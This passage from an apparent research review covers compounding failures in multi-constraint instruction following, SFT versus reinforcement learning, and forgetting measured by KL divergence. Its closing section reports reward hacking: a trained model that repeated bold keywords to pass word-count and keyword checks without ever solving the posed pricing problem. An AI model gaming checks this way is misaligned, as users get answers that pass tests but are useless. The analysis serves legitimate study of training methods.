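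Vasileva's models met between 12% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 80% (GPT-5.5) of individual constraints when given eight at once. If each model met constraints independently, its rate of meeting all eight would be its individual rate raised to the eighth power. The average of these results is 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of it. This leaves about four percentage points of the observed rate unexplained.

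Differences in difficulty between constraint types make a model more likely to meet every constraint in a prompt only if easy constraints tend to occur together. For example, a model might meet an easy type 80% of the time and a hard type 2% of the time. If each prompt draws two constraints at random, the model meets both on 16.8% of prompts, the same as if it met every constraint 41% of the time. If half the prompts had two easy constraints and half had two hard ones, it would meet both on 32% of prompts.

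The filter for impossible combinations could have caused some grouping of this kind, because it rejected about 82% of random sets of eight constraints. But when Vasileva predicted success from the pass rates of the particular constraints in each prompt, the prediction was still about four points too low. This prediction is a rough guide, since it was 26 points too low even for prompts with one constraint.

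The rest most likely comes from answers that fail almost every constraint at once. The models had to put their final text between answer tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When the tags were missing, the program checked the whole output, including any reasoning, so many constraints failed together. Refusals have a similar effect, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts that they failed but that were possible to satisfy.

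If every answer from Gemini and DeepSeek had met either all eight constraints or none, the average all-constraints rate would have been at most 2.8 points higher. The same assumption for the two GPT models adds at most another 3.2 points. Together, these maximum increases are larger than the gap.

This qualifies Vasileva's finding that failures are nearly independent. She measured the correlation between failures on each pair of constraints, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The average was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature, such as two constraints that set the number of sentences. For each pair she used the median across models, which gives little weight to the few models whose answers often fail many constraints at once.

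Even weak correlations matter over eight constraints. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model for successes that cluster, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair of constraints would raise the chance of satisfying all eight from 0.08% to about 0.5%.

Near-independence shows that few pairs of constraints clash, but it does not explain the failure of carry-over in these data, which is that each constraint becomes harder to meet as others are added.

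### Plans, second passes and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies that need no training, each on three models. Asking for a plan before the answer made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same token budget. Asking a model to check and revise its answer raised the all-constraints rate by 0.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Taking the best of five attempts helped more, but the largest gains were only 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. The five texts were almost always different, so the models were repeating the same mistakes in different words. This bears on the view that training can only strengthen existing ability, because it means that a model can sometimes follow some long prompts, but fewer than its single-attempt score suggests.

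A larger output budget alone helped DeepSeek V4 Pro about as much as the best of these remedies. Without a plan, it raised the point at which the model fell below half from three constraints to five. Some of the decline in the main results therefore reflects models that ran out of space while reasoning. This cannot explain all of the decline, because Llama 3.1 405B always used the answer tags and still fell from 62% on single constraints to 43% per constraint at eight.

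All of these models had finished training, so the results describe the problem without showing which training method caused it.

### Training with more constraints per prompt

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the number of constraints in GRPO training, using prompts with one constraint, then up to two, and so on up to six. Training with up to five or six worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. On IFBench, the best result also came from training with more than one constraint per prompt.

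Practice on long prompts therefore carried over to short ones. Neither test has prompts long enough to measure the reverse, which matters more here.

The benefit may also have little to do with combining constraints. The reward added up the results of the separate checks, so an answer to a six-constraint prompt gave the model feedback on six constraints instead of one. A fair control would use the same total number of constraints, with one per prompt. If a model trained this way did equally well, the gain would come from the amount of practice. That would favour the training-data explanation without showing that combinations were necessary.

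Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, tested whether training on easy prompts helps with harder ones, but for image generation. Their prompts describe coloured shapes, for example three red circles to the left of two blue squares, and a program checks the picture. Reinforcement learning on these checks raised the accuracy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 2.8% to 28.3%. Training only on simple scenes, each with constraints from at most one family such as counting or position, also improved results on harder scenes.

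This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, but the constraints are visual. Li and colleagues point out that text constraints mostly govern separate properties, while visual ones can conflict in less obvious ways. For example, any two of the requirements "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" can be met together, but all three cannot.

### Instructions whose parts depend on one another

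In writing, the most direct evidence on dependent constraints comes from ComplexBench, the benchmark from Wen and colleagues that includes sequences and conditions. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* reports results by structure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after reinforcement learning. The last column shows the untrained model when people had already broken the instruction into its parts:

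| Structure | Before training | After training | Untrained, instruction broken down |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints apply together | 85.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| Tasks in sequence | 71.0 | 76.2 | 73.2 |
| Conditions | 65.7 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Conditions and sequences | 62.7 | 63.0 | 65.9 |

Before training, the model scored 20 points lower on conditional instructions than on those whose constraints all apply together. Breaking the instruction down for it recovered about five of those points, so part of the difficulty is working out what the instruction requires.

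Training helped with sequences and with conditions, but hardly at all when the two were combined. Its effect on conditional instructions was erratic, with the score falling by four points at the lowest level of nesting, rising by seven at the next and falling by almost three at the deepest. The training prompts already included sequences and conditions, so the test instructions were new but had familiar structures.

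SFT lowered the ComplexBench scores of five of the six models tested, while reinforcement learning lowered only one model's score and beat SFT on all six. However, the reinforcement-learning runs also used about 13,000 maths problems and included an SFT term that imitated expert answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing imitation with reinforcement learning.

Simply asking the 7-billion-parameter model to reason before answering lowered its score from 74.5 to 72.0. The researchers found that the reasoning mostly paraphrased the instruction. Vasileva's planning prompt didn't help either, so models may need training before planning helps them.

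### Programs that truly need two steps

Researchers can control dependent steps more tightly in programs and puzzles, because a later operation works on the result of an earlier one. These tasks resemble sequential and conditional instructions more than the separate constraints in the Lisbon prompt.

Ma and Anand showed Qwen3-8B three pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and asked it to write the program that produced the change. The programs draw on 119 operations, such as rotating or recolouring, and the model could not write any of them before training. They then trained it with SFT on 450 examples with one operation and 100 with two.

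The researchers varied whether the 100 examples really required two steps. Flipping a grid top to bottom and then left to right takes two operations, but a single half-turn gives the same result. Even a program that does need two steps can be illustrated with uninformative grids. If every grid is symmetrical, for instance, a flip changes nothing, so a one-step program fits the examples equally well.

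The table gives the share of new two-step tasks that the model solved in at least one of 64 attempts:

| Two-step training examples | Grids chosen to rule out shortcuts | Ordinary grids |
|---|---|---|
| Program needs two steps | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| One step would do the same | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Without any two-step examples in training, the score was zero, so skill with single operations did not carry over at all. With 250 suitable examples, it reached 33.6%. This top figure leaves out one of seven training runs, which went badly. With that run included, the average is 16.4%.

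This result strongly supports the training-data explanation, at least in this domain, because the share of tasks solved ranged from almost none to nearly one in five while the loss and the number of examples stayed the same. It also counts against the idea that imitation can never teach a model to combine skills. But the skill SFT taught was narrow. After training on 250 two-step examples, the model solved only 2.2% of three-step tasks.

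Reinforcement learning with GRPO added almost nothing. Starting from the model that had seen only single operations, GRPO left the two-step score at 1% or less. That model had found no correct program for any of 500 two-step tasks in 512 attempts each, so GRPO had no correct programs to reward. Starting from a model that had learned from 100 two-step examples, GRPO added 2.1 points with 64 attempts per task, but the advantage disappeared with 512 attempts. Starting from a stronger model, it made no detectable difference. These results fit the view that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model can already do.

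Ma and Anand also ran a small version of the experiment in ordinary language, using questions that supposedly require facts from two passages. Training on questions that truly needed both passages gave a score of 0.79 on similar questions, compared with 0.75 after training on questions that one passage could answer. The effect was in the same direction as before but much smaller, and the method for sorting the questions was approximate.

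### Puzzles in which reinforcement learning did help

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, reached a more favourable verdict on reinforcement learning. They used string puzzles like those of Yuan and colleagues, with 24 functions and ten rules for which earlier results a later step should use. After SFT on three-step problems, the model practised either single functions or three-step problems with reinforcement learning. The test used four-step problems with new combinations:

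| Training | Four-step problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

Training on single functions carried over to some extent, but training on combinations produced a gain over SFT nearly four times as large. In another experiment, the researchers removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning data. Adding the functions back on their own did not restore performance on longer problems, but adding back combinations that used them largely restored it.

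With SFT alone, the model seemed to rely on having seen a combination in training. It solved 83% of three-step problems with combinations from its training data, but only 22% of those with new ones. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 98% and 55%, but a gap in the SFT data limited the improvement. When the SFT data left out four functions, the model solved only 36% of problems with new combinations after reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement-learning data included every function.

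Kong and colleagues explain these results as a division of labour. In their account, SFT supplies examples of the functions at work, and reinforcement learning separates the useful steps from the particular examples in which they appeared. Their argument can be put in one formula. Suppose a step occurs in a share q of the model's answers. Answers with the step succeed at rate a, answers without it at rate b, and the overall success rate is s. Among successful answers, the step is then more common by

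q(1 − q)(a − b) / s

Suppose a model splits a long sentence to avoid a comma in 10% of its answers. Those answers succeed 30% of the time and the others 10%, so the overall success rate is 12%. Among the successful answers, 25% split the sentence, 15 points more than among all answers, and training can reinforce this increase. If the model never splits sentences, the increase is zero.

Under the formula, a new combination can be rare at the start, but it must occur sometimes. That may be why the two studies disagree. After SFT, Kong's model solved 22% of new three-step problems. In the grid tasks, even a model that had seen 100 two-step examples solved only about 20% of the tasks within 64 attempts. GRPO sampled 64 answers per task, so about four in five groups of answers to two-step tasks would have contained no correct answer.

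The string puzzles also name the functions to apply, whereas in the grid tasks the model has to discover the program. Ma and Anand suggest that the results also differ because the earlier positive ones came from domains in which pre-training had already given the model relevant skills. Instructions with constraints are closer to the puzzles in both respects, because the prompt states the constraints and base models have read plenty of text in different styles and formats.

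Kong's results do not establish that reinforcement learning caused the better generalisation. Their main comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, so the second model had more training. They also found that reinforcement learning worked best when its combinations did not overlap with those in the SFT data. A model trained that way sees more combinations in total, which could explain the benefit. Yuan and colleagues ran a more closely controlled comparison, in which SFT on the model's own correct answers did much worse than reinforcement learning on two-step problems.

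### What counts as a combination in training data

Both studies imply that developers should train on combinations, and the grid experiment also implies that a shortcut must not be enough to solve them. Constraint data can contain shortcuts similar to the one-step shortcuts in that experiment. For example, a request for a short poem with no digits, at most 20 sentences and no mention of tax law has three constraints, but almost any short poem meets them all. A model can also learn to ignore the condition in a conditional instruction if the first branch is right in every training example.

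Datasets that derive constraints from finished answers, such as RECAST, are especially prone to this problem. Developers could reduce it by sampling answers to the request without its constraints and discarding any constraint that most of those answers already meet. For conditional instructions, they could write two versions of each prompt that differ only in the detail that determines which branch applies, so the model has to apply the condition to get both right.

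## Does training for one skill erase others?

Training a model to follow constraints may weaken its other skills, such as mathematics or open-ended chat. Training it on something else may also weaken constraint following, so that a model fine-tuned on mathematics starts using commas where the user has banned them. People often confuse these two effects. The first is a drawback of teaching constraints, while the second means that developers have to protect constraint following in every later stage of training.

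The leading explanation for both losses is that training moves the model's probabilities further than the new task requires.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs y is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

where Σ adds up the terms for all outputs. The result is zero if P and Q are identical. The order matters because P(y) weights each term, so the divergence is large when P often produces something that Q rarely does.

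In training, KL divergence measures the difference between the model being trained and a fixed distribution. Forward KL takes the fixed distribution as its first argument, and reverse KL takes the model first.

Suppose that at one point in a text, the starting model writes a comma half the time, "and" 40% of the time and a full stop 10% of the time. Models A and B have both learned to avoid the comma:

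| | Comma | "and" | Full stop | Forward KL from the start | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 2% | 78% | 20% | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 2% | 10% | 88% | 1.95 | 1.71 |

Both models comply with the ban equally well. Model A uses the two alternatives in almost the original proportions, while model B has switched to full stops, so model B has moved further from the original model by either measure. Forward KL is especially sensitive to outputs that a model stops producing. If model A stopped using commas entirely and wrote "and" 80% of the time and a full stop 20% of the time, its forward KL would be infinite but its reverse KL would be only 0.69.

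### Forgetting grows with distance

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) found that forgetting increases with the forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. A developer could therefore estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT or GRPO under different settings, then tested old abilities on six benchmarks, including IFEval. With GRPO, the benchmark scores barely changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, the new skill improved only as those scores fell, most sharply for models trained on mathematics. The GRPO runs used no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain GRPO's advantage.

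To study the cause more closely, the team used a small network that labels handwritten digits. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the task had many correct solutions, as a request for a leaflet does. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and the team measured how much of that skill it lost.

In the digit task, a single curve based on forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, but the size of the changes to the network's parameters accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how the team measured it. In the language-model experiments, a curve based on forward KL accounted for 71%.

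To test whether the distance causes forgetting or only predicts it, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the distance directly. For the digit task, they calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest shift from the starting network. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting.

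They then compared four training methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own fresh answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Answers from other models | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the correct answers that the model has just sampled. Since it caused little forgetting, the imitation loss alone is not enough to cause the damage, which depended on the source of the answers.

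The comma example shows why training a model on its own answers keeps it close to its starting point. If developers sample from the starting model and discard every output with a comma, the remaining outputs use "and" 80% of the time and a full stop 20% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that always comply, this kind of filtering produces the one with the smallest reverse KL. Example answers from a writer who prefers full stops would instead pull the model towards B, although the ban doesn't require that.

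The minimum reverse KL is −log p, where p is the fraction of the starting model's answers that already comply. This is 0.69 if half the answers comply and 4.6 if one in a hundred does. Learning a difficult combination of constraints therefore requires a larger shift from the starting model, even with on-policy data, and may increase the risk of forgetting.

The team also proves that repeated on-policy updates end at the closest fully successful solution, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. They have no explanation for why a shift on the new task should disturb old abilities. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

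### Why reinforcement learning can leave old knowledge alone

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also conclude that on-policy data protect old abilities, but they measure distance from the ideal model for the new task rather than the starting model. SFT minimises the forward KL from this ideal model, provided the example answers come from it, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL.

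Forward KL is high when a model gives low probability to any kind of answer that is likely under the target distribution, so minimizing it spreads the model's probability across all of them. Reverse KL is high when the model gives high probability to answers that are unlikely under the target, so it can stay low even if the model produces only one kind of good answer. Because reinforcement learning is associated with reverse KL, one might expect it to cause more forgetting.

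Chen and colleagues tested this with a simple simulation in which the ideal is a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model could form only one hump, that hump had to move away from the old knowledge to cover the new task. In that case, reverse KL reduced the overlap with the old hump by 0.70, slightly more than the 0.64 for forward KL.

The result changed when the model started with two humps. Reverse KL moved the spare hump towards the new task and left the other almost untouched. Forward KL took probability from the old hump to cover the new task, and the overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. The two-hump version is probably the better analogy, because a language model can give many kinds of answer. Even there, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task lay far from anything the model already did.

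Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL predicts forgetting in two small language models. They trained each on constraints, on the knowledge test MMLU or on a number puzzle called Countdown. Over all 18 runs, the correlation between forward KL from the starting model and forgetting was 0.52, which means a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. The runs on constraints look more regular:

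| Training on constraints | Llama 3.2 1B: KL | Llama 3.2 1B: average drop on other tests | Qwen2.5 1.5B: KL | Qwen2.5 1.5B: average drop on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 points | 1.5 | 0.6 points |
| SFT on the starting model's own correct answers | 52.4 | 6.9 points | 25.0 | 3.0 points |
| SFT on a 70B model's correct answers | 61.1 | 26.2 points | 47.8 | 6.2 points |

For both models, a larger KL divergence was associated with more forgetting, except when training on MMLU. There, SFT on each model's own answers produced a smaller KL divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers but caused more forgetting.

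KL values also differ greatly between tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved the Llama model by 70.6 without lowering its average score, while SFT on constraints moved it by 61.1 and lowered the score by 26 points. Pooling the tasks may therefore have weakened the correlation. KL seems useful for comparing runs on the same data, but these results do not support a fixed KL limit beyond which a model starts to forget.

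### What training on constraints costs

Two teams who used GRPO on constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues, reached different verdicts on the damage to general abilities. The table gives scores before and after this training, with the starting model at the top of each column:

| Test | Pyatkin: *Tülu 3* after DPO | Peng: *Tülu 3* after SFT | Peng: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
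|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 33.5 → 21.3 | 7.9 → 22.0 | 16.6 → 15.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 → 83.2 | 78.8 → 83.4 | 87.0 → 90.0 |
| Knowledge: MMLU for Pyatkin, the harder MMLU-Pro for Peng | 68.7 → 66.4 | 36.4 → 36.0 | 54.3 → 54.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 68.7 → 68.9 | 67.4 → 67.9 | 21.5 → 32.2 |

The only large loss is in chat quality, and only in the run by Pyatkin and colleagues. The two *Tülu 3* models finished with almost the same AlpacaEval score, one after falling and the other after rising. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the SFT version got 12.4 in one team's evaluation and 7.9 in the other's. Still, they suggest that training on constraints undid more than half of the 21 points DPO had added to chat quality, and that a model that had not been through DPO had no such gain to lose.

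That cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues trained two finished chat models on constraints with GRPO and saw little damage. They used about 13,000 constraint prompts from *Tülu 3*, and also ran SFT on answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written to these prompts, keeping only answers that passed the checks:

| Model | Training | Gain on held-out constraint prompts | Average drop on other tests | AlpacaEval |
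|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT | 25.2 points | 27.8 points | 41.6 → 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GRPO | 18.4 points | 3.4 points | 41.6 → 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | 24.2 points | 5.6 points | 36.5 → 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GRPO | 17.0 points | 0.2 points | 36.5 → 35.2 |

The other tests covered knowledge, mathematics, the number puzzle and safety.

GRPO may have done less harm here because training was shorter. Chen and colleagues went through their prompts twice, which took about 200 updates, while a typical run by Pyatkin and colleagues took 2,000. Chen's main GRPO runs also had a KL penalty. Removing it generally made little difference to the balance between gains and losses, except in Llama models trained on constraints. A penalty may therefore matter in just this case, even if it isn't the main reason that models forget less with reinforcement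 learning.

SFT caused more damage than GRPO, but it also taught the models more about the constraints they trained on. SFT's larger gains on held-out prompts do not show better generalisation, because those prompts used familiar types of constraint. In a separate test of SFT on the starting model's own answers, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model still had not caught up on the target task after ten passes through the data.

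There is less evidence on DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues report only IFEval and IFBench scores for their DPO runs. DPO on pairs that targeted constraints raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by about one point in the checklist experiments and about three points in the MuSC experiments. Chat quality can evidently survive such training, but these scores do not measure mathematics or knowledge. None of these studies compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning by training the same model on the same constraint data and then running the same general tests.

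### What other training does to constraint following

The losses in the other direction can be larger. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight had been through SFT on mathematics, eight on coding and three on estimating the nutritional content of meals. These are averages for the first two groups, with all-constraints rates under strict scoring for IFEval:

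| Test | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics models** | | |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| MathIF, constraints on answers to maths problems | 50.1% | 21.3% |
| **Coding models** | | |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Programs with exactly three comment lines, as requested | 31.5% | 19.1% |

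In one MathIF problem, the fine-tuned model found the correct polynomial remainder but called it "R", although the instruction allowed only lowercase letters. The nutrition models, trained on English meal descriptions, lost even more of their ability to follow instructions. When given a description in another language and asked to answer in it, they did so 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%.

Most of these models came from a public repository, so their training data and settings varied. The averages show that the problem is common among specialised models, but they don't show how much of it is unavoidable with SFT.

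Cheng and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training two models on mathematics with either SFT or GRPO. They report per-constraint rates on IFEval:

| Model | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 66.2% | 22.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 69.3% | 23.9% | 68.1% |

GRPO therefore harmed constraint following much less, but did not fully preserve it. The Qwen model's IFEval score fell further, to 56.7%, when the team added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics in its GRPO training.

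The size of the drop that Cheng and colleagues found after SFT is hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' finding that similar training first lowered Qwen3-14B's IFEval score and then raised it above its starting level. Cheng and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes through the data, so they may have tested their models before the scores recovered, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

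Some of the apparent loss of knowledge in Cheng's results is probably a failure to answer in the required form. After SFT, both models scored 0% on HaluEval, which asks for a yes-or-no verdict. Random guessing would score far higher, so the models must usually have failed to give a readable verdict.

Cheng and colleagues argue that SFT does less damage when teacher and student are well matched. When trained on answers from a Qwen model, the Qwen student improved on several tests of knowledge and planning, while Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. In their simplified theory, reinforcement learning can reinforce any strategy that solves the training problems and keeps the model's existing preferences among the strategies it reinforces, whereas SFT reinforces only the strategies in the examples. Training on a poorly matched teacher's answers may therefore replace more of what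 the student already does.

However, the match made no visible difference on constraint following, where the Qwen model lost 44 points and Gemma lost 45. Gemma also had more ability to lose on other tests, because it started as a finished assistant and Qwen started as a base model. The small models that Chen and colleagues trained on constraints are better evidence for the value of a close match. They lost less when they learned from their own answers than from a larger model's, although the reverse was true when they were trained on MMLU.

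### Counting lost answers one by one

An average score can hide forgetting, because new correct answers offset lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. It counts a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer, meaning that later training improved an earlier ability.

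Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 70 afterwards. The ten-point drop doesn't show how many correct answers the model lost, because it could have lost ten and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 15.

Lucky guesses complicate the count, since a model may guess right before training and wrong afterwards without forgetting anything. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that change from right to wrong by chance as

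(1 − a) · (1 − b) / (k − 1)

where a is the share correct before training and b the share correct afterwards. With four options, this gives 0.2 · 0.3 / 3, or 2%. If the model lost ten correct answers, the corrected figure for forgetting is therefore 8%. (The paper's own version of this example says about 6%, which does not follow from its formula.) The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options.

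The team applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found much less forgetting than earlier research had suggested. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason caused similar losses and larger gains.

Further training of instruction-tuned models had little effect when the dataset was small. With large datasets, losses were small to moderate for models trained on a broad mixture and consistently large for models trained narrowly on code.

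Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns for SFT and reinforcement learning, and grouped the two together. This seems to conflict with the controlled experiments, where reinforcement learning had a clear advantage. But Harmon and colleagues studied released models that differed in data, size and developer, which could easily have hidden a real difference between the methods.

When they read individual answers, they found that weaker instruction following might explain many of the apparent losses. When the options were numbers, some coding models gave a number instead of the letter the prompt required. Others put the answer inside Python code. The models may still have known these answers, so a newly wrong answer does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

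There is some evidence that SFT also changes models' internal representations. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent Wikipedia passages before and after training on an unrelated task. On a scale where 1 means that the same passages remain neighbours, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task.

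Counting item by item would also suit constraints. A model that learns to avoid commas but forgets how to keep to three sentences might have the same IFEval score as before, even though it has become worse for users who need short answers.

### Ways to reduce the damage

The most direct remedy is to train the model on answers it has recently written. Chen and colleagues tried this with Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and then trains on the correct ones. Two Qwen models trained this way on following constraints or on MMLU showed little or no forgetting. On the target task, they did about as well as, or better than, models trained on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers.

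Answers from the starting model alone were not enough, because they become off-policy as training changes the model. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO. Neither method would help much with a constraint that the model never satisfies.

*Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hinted Decoding, which rewrites existing answers in a style closer to the model's own when the model cannot yet produce good ones. The method runs the model both with and without the reference answer and combines the two sets of probabilities for each next token. When the version with the reference is confident, its choice dominates, which helps keep the content correct. When that version is unsure, usually about wording, the method follows what the model would have written without the reference.

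They also change the SFT loss so that surprising tokens have less influence. The new loss multiplies each token's usual penalty by p^γ, where

γ = exp( −(log p + H) )

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token, and H is its entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A token with a probability of 1% gets a weight close to zero if the model was almost certain of another token, but it keeps more weight if the model was uncertain among many.

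This method could be a poor fit for constraints. A model that ignores a ban on commas may be almost certain of a comma where the example has "and". The model needs to learn from that "and", but the method would nearly ignore it. The main result in *Towards On-Policy SFT* is that the two techniques together generalise better than DPO and SimPO, which does not show how much constraint following they preserve.

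Another common approach is replay, which mixes older training data into the new run. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pre-training text into RLHF and greatly reduced the performance losses on their public tests. Replay can be expected to protect only the skills that the added data cover. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, extra coding problems improved coding but not constraint following. A developer who wants to preserve constraint following should probably include prompts with constraints in later training.

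To reduce the loss of chat quality after training on constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score to the automatic checks. The resulting model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 21.3 for the version trained on checks alone, which recovered more than four fifths of the loss. But it scored only 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for the checks-only version, so most of the improvement on unseen constraints disappeared. The run with the reward model was fairly short, at 1,100 updates, which may explain part of both differences.

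Averaging the parameters of the old and new models was less successful. Harmon and colleagues found that mixing even a small share of the base model into two specialised models made them worse. A third model improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate number of answers. The researchers averaged only two models at a time, whereas earlier work often combined eight or more.

The largest measured recovery of constraint following comes from a method that does not change the fine-tuned model. Tang and colleagues give the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which writes the final version. They instruct the original model to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

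For the mathematics models, the IFEval score rose to 69.8%, recovering 92% of the loss, while the AIME score was 53.8%, about two points below the fine-tuned models. For the coding models, IFEval rose to 74.8%, recovering 99% of the loss, and LiveCodeBench stayed at 53.4%. Recovery was weaker when the same answer had to be mathematically correct and satisfy constraints. On MathIF, the share of answers that met the constraints rose from 21.3% to 45.8%, still four points below the original models.

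The method depends on the original model's ability. At 7 billion parameters, that model often returned only the final result in a box, leaving out words or sections that the instruction required. MathIF scores for constraints stayed an average of 7.5 points below the original level with 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 1.8 points with 32-billion-parameter models. The method avoids retraining, but it runs two models for every request, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

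## Does rewarding automatic checks teach instruction following or only passing the checks?

Pyatkin and colleagues saw chat quality drop after training a model on constraints. Forgetting may explain the drop, but their reward depended only on the constraints, so GRPO could also have taught the model to neglect the task. RLVR avoids some problems of SFT and preference learning because the model trains on its own answers and a program rarely makes mistakes when checking a constraint such as the number of commas. But the program gives a useless answer the same reward as a useful one if both satisfy the constraint, which leaves room for reward hacking.

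### Answers that pass without answering

In one prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues, the trained model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. Its answer also had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords. The model repeatedly wrote the five keywords in bold. It never reached the solution, a cut of 19.6 yuan, but repeating bold keywords provides the required words and highlights and, eventually, the required length.

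To see how common the problem was, the team removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer fulfilled the rest of the request. On both tests, the model scored lower after RLVR than before. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, because an answer that obeys an unusual rule can look odd to a judge that hasn't seen the rule. Comparing only answers that meet the constraints would separate the drop in quality that comes unavoidably from obeying them from the drop that comes from neglecting the task.

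Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly released models, which met more constraints after RLVR but gave worse answers. They also found that leading models can get full marks on such benchmarks for answers with little content. Some gains on unseen constraints may therefore be less valuable than they look, since almost any constraint is easier to meet when the answer doesn't have to be useful.

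### Adding a reward model to the checks

The reward model that Pyatkin and colleagues added to protect chat quality enters the reward as follows:

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > α

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ α

F = V, if V ≤ 0

- V is the reward from the checks, added up over the constraints.
- S is the reward model's score for the answer.
- α is a threshold. The team set it to 7, roughly the reward model's average score.
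- F is the final reward.

The threshold turns the reward model's score into a pass or a fail, so the language model gains nothing by pushing S far above 7. The table compares this reward with the checks alone:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*Tülu 3* after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

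The combined reward kept only 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval and 4.5 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench.

The formula may explain part of that loss. Suppose each constraint is worth one point. An answer that meets four of five constraints and passes the threshold earns 5, while one that meets all five but falls below the threshold earns 4.5. Training would favour the answer that breaks a constraint. Increasing the reward per constraint or giving the bonus only to answers that meet every constraint would prevent this.

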